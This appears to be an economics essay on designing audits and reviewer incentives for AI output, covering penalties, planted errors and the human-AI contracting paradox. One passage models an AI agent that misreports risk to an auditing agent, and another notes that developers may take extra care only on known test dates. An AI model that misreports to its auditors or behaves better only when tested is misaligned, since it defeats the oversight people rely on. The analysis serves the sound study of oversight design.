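Nobody could audit a quarter of a popular chatbot's answers, but a larger penalty can make up for a lower auditing rate. Suppose the developer pays $100 for each fault the auditor finds. If it can choose between only two levels of care, auditing 0.25% of outputs is enough to make it choose the higher one. If it can choose any level of care, auditing 1% reduces errors to 1.25%. Larger penalties therefore do improve accuracy when the checking rate is fixed.

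An auditor needs a random sample of real outputs, a reliable way to judge them and the power to make each fault expensive for the developer. Large business customers come closest to meeting these requirements, because they have their own outputs and can write penalties into their contracts. An insurer could adjust a developer's premium based on the results. A regulator would have to obtain users' conversations, which raises privacy problems, or submit test questions that the developer could not distinguish from real ones.

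The audits that exist in late 2026 mostly have a purpose other than counting wrong answers. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. These auditors will monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits.

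The companies made their original commitment in a September accord with the White House. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the inspection game supports the objection. An auditor the developer chooses and pays may lose the client by reporting too many faults, so the auditor also has a reason to skimp.

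Desai also describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC, which combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Regular retesting is closer to a committed audit, but if developers know the dates, they can take more care during the tests than between them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The highest is continuous verification that can withstand deception. The lowest, according to Fortune (2026), involves limited access and resembles the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. Only the upper levels would come close to the committed auditor in the model, and they concern safety and security rather than everyday accuracy.

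One AI agent can also audit another. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model an agent that may misreport the risk of a proposal to a second agent, which audits some reports. If the first agent gains 2 when a bad proposal is accepted and loses 8 when an audit exposes it, it has nothing to gain on average from misreporting once the chance of detection reaches 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. In their simulated trades, the second agent approved few bad proposals at any audit intensity, which makes it hard to credit the audits. Bańka and Chudziak give more credit to a rule that made the first agent state its claims in a form the second could check.

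### The contracting paradox

Companies that want people to check AI output can pay them to do it. If the only reward is a bonus for each error caught, a check earns the bonus with probability de, so the bonus must be at least

k/(de).

At an error rate of 2.5%, this is 1/(0.8 × 0.025) = $50. At 0.1%, it is $1,250. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the general problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, and that a company may rationally give up on oversight or even prefer a less reliable system.

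One advantage of a bonus for each caught error is that the company still pays $1 per check on average, because bonuses become rarer as they become larger. But the reviewer's income becomes unpredictable. At an error rate of 0.1%, someone who checks 100 outputs a day would earn a bonus about once every 12 or 13 days. The company also has to keep a record of what the AI wrote to tell which outputs the reviewer corrected.

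Paying for correct final work is far more expensive. A check improves the final output only when it catches an error, so the payment must again be k/(de). But the company owes it on nearly every output, including those that were right from the start. At an error rate of 0.1%, the company would pay about $1,250 per output to motivate a check that costs the reviewer $1.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that ordinary spot checks don't solve this. If the company verifies only a tenth of the outputs and pays only for those, each payment has to be ten times as large. More elaborate rules, such as a single bonus for a faultless month, might slow the increase. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still grows without limit as errors approach zero, but their lower bound for such rules grows only with the logarithm of 1/e, where e is the error rate.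 For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, this bound less than doubles when errors fall from 2.5% to 0.1%, whereas the simple payment rises 25-fold. The severity of the paradox at realistic error rates therefore depends on how well a company can design the pay.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) explains why some companies will stop paying for careful work, using a model in which AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose a good result is worth $100 to a firm. Careful work always produces one and costs the worker $10 in effort, while careless work succeeds 80% of the time and costs $6. A careless worker saves $4 but loses the payment one time in five, so the firm has to pay $20 per good result to make careful work worthwhile. The firm then keeps $80, more than the $74 it would make on average from careless work.

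Now AI reduces the two effort costs to $9 and $3. Carelessness saves the worker $6, so the firm would have to pay $30 for care and would keep only $70. It makes $77 if it accepts careless work and pays just enough to cover the worker's effort. The firm therefore switches to accepting careless work, although its profit is lower than before AI. The worker used to earn $10 more than the effort cost and now only breaks even. The firm can't always avoid this by refusing to buy AI, because workers may start using it on their own.

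### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in items for which the company already knows the right answer. Suppose the company plants an error in 5% of items and pays a bonus whenever a reviewer finds one. The bonus needs to be only 1/(0.8 × 0.05) = $25, even if the AI's own error rate is 0.1%. Reviewers don't know which items contain planted errors, so they have to check every item, and they also find real errors. The average payment is again $1 per item, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors.

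Planting errors doesn't work if reviewers can recognise them without checking. A company can create as many as it needs by altering the AI's answers, but the alterations may look unnatural. It can also reuse real mistakes that were corrected earlier, which are harder to recognise but limited in supply. Yin and colleagues suggest combining the two. Before anyone uses the work, the company must also correct any planted errors that reviewers missed.

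In tests, the scheme reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% with survey data and about 70% with protein data. These figures are what a company could save if people respond to bonuses as the theory assumes. Yin and colleagues did not test that assumption, because they calculated reviewers' effort from their model rather than observing real reviewers.

Planted errors would also help a company keep a promise to check 26% of outputs, because reviewers would still have errors to find once the developer became careful. They may help reviewers stay alert.

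If real errors cluster in predictable places, a company may not need to plant fake ones. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that oversight costs less when an AI system is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose errors average 0.1%, but 90% of them occur in a known 2% of the items. The error rate in those items is 4.5%, so a bonus of about $28 would motivate checks there. The company can leave the other 98% unchecked and still catch 72% of all errors.

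### Rewarding the effort of checking

A company that can observe its reviewers, for example by recording which sources they open, can pay them directly for checking. In the developer model, paying 50 cents per check has the same effect as halving k. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a reason to change incentives instead of only training people: the usual incentives lead even rational, well-informed users to rely too much on AI. But reviewers who are paid to open sources may open them without reading them.

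A reward can also change who does the work. Huang and colleagues find that, when workers can choose whether to hand a task to an AI, stronger incentives can help the institution up to a point and then harm it, or harm it first and then help. The values from their main example, in which a worker succeeds 75% of the time unaided and the AI 65%, can illustrate how a reward might do both.

In one example, two workers are equally good at finding errors, and a reward offsets 30% of the effort of verifying. Doing the task herself takes the slow worker 3 units of effort and the fast worker 1.3.

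| | Without the reward | With the reward | Change in the institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow worker** | Hands the task to the AI unchecked, 65% success | Hands it over and verifies, 69% success | +0.75 |
| **Fast worker** | Does the task herself, 75% success | Hands it over and verifies, 71% success | −1.09 |

The reward gives the slow worker a reason to start checking. It also leads the fast worker to hand the AI a task that she does better herself, because being paid to verify is now easier. Both changes increase total checking, but the institution gains only from the slow worker's. It would do better to offer the reward only for tasks that people already hand to the AI.

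### When less checking is the better choice

If errors are rare and inexpensive, a company may not need to restore checking. If 0.1% of outputs contain a fault and a missed fault costs $50, an unchecked output costs the user 5 cents on average. A check would save 4 of those 5 cents and cost $1. Planted errors could make people check, but the company would lose 96 cents on each output checked. At this error rate, checking everything is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs more than $1,250.

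A company can safely stop checking only if two conditions hold. First, its estimate of the harm from errors must include rare disasters, because one $1 million fault in every 500,000 outputs adds $2 to the average loss per output. Second, the low error rate must not depend on the checks. Checks can stop safely if the developer is accurate because accuracy has become easy, but errors will rise if it was accurate because customers would otherwise catch its mistakes.

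A small random sample can reveal such a rise. Suppose a company receives 100,000 outputs a month and checks 1,000 of them, at a cost of one cent per output received. If the error rate is still 0.1%, the reviewers will find about one fault, and if it has risen to 1%, they will find about eight. If the company returned to fuller checks after finding four or more faults, it would have a false alarm in about 1% of months and would detect the rise within a month 96% of the time.
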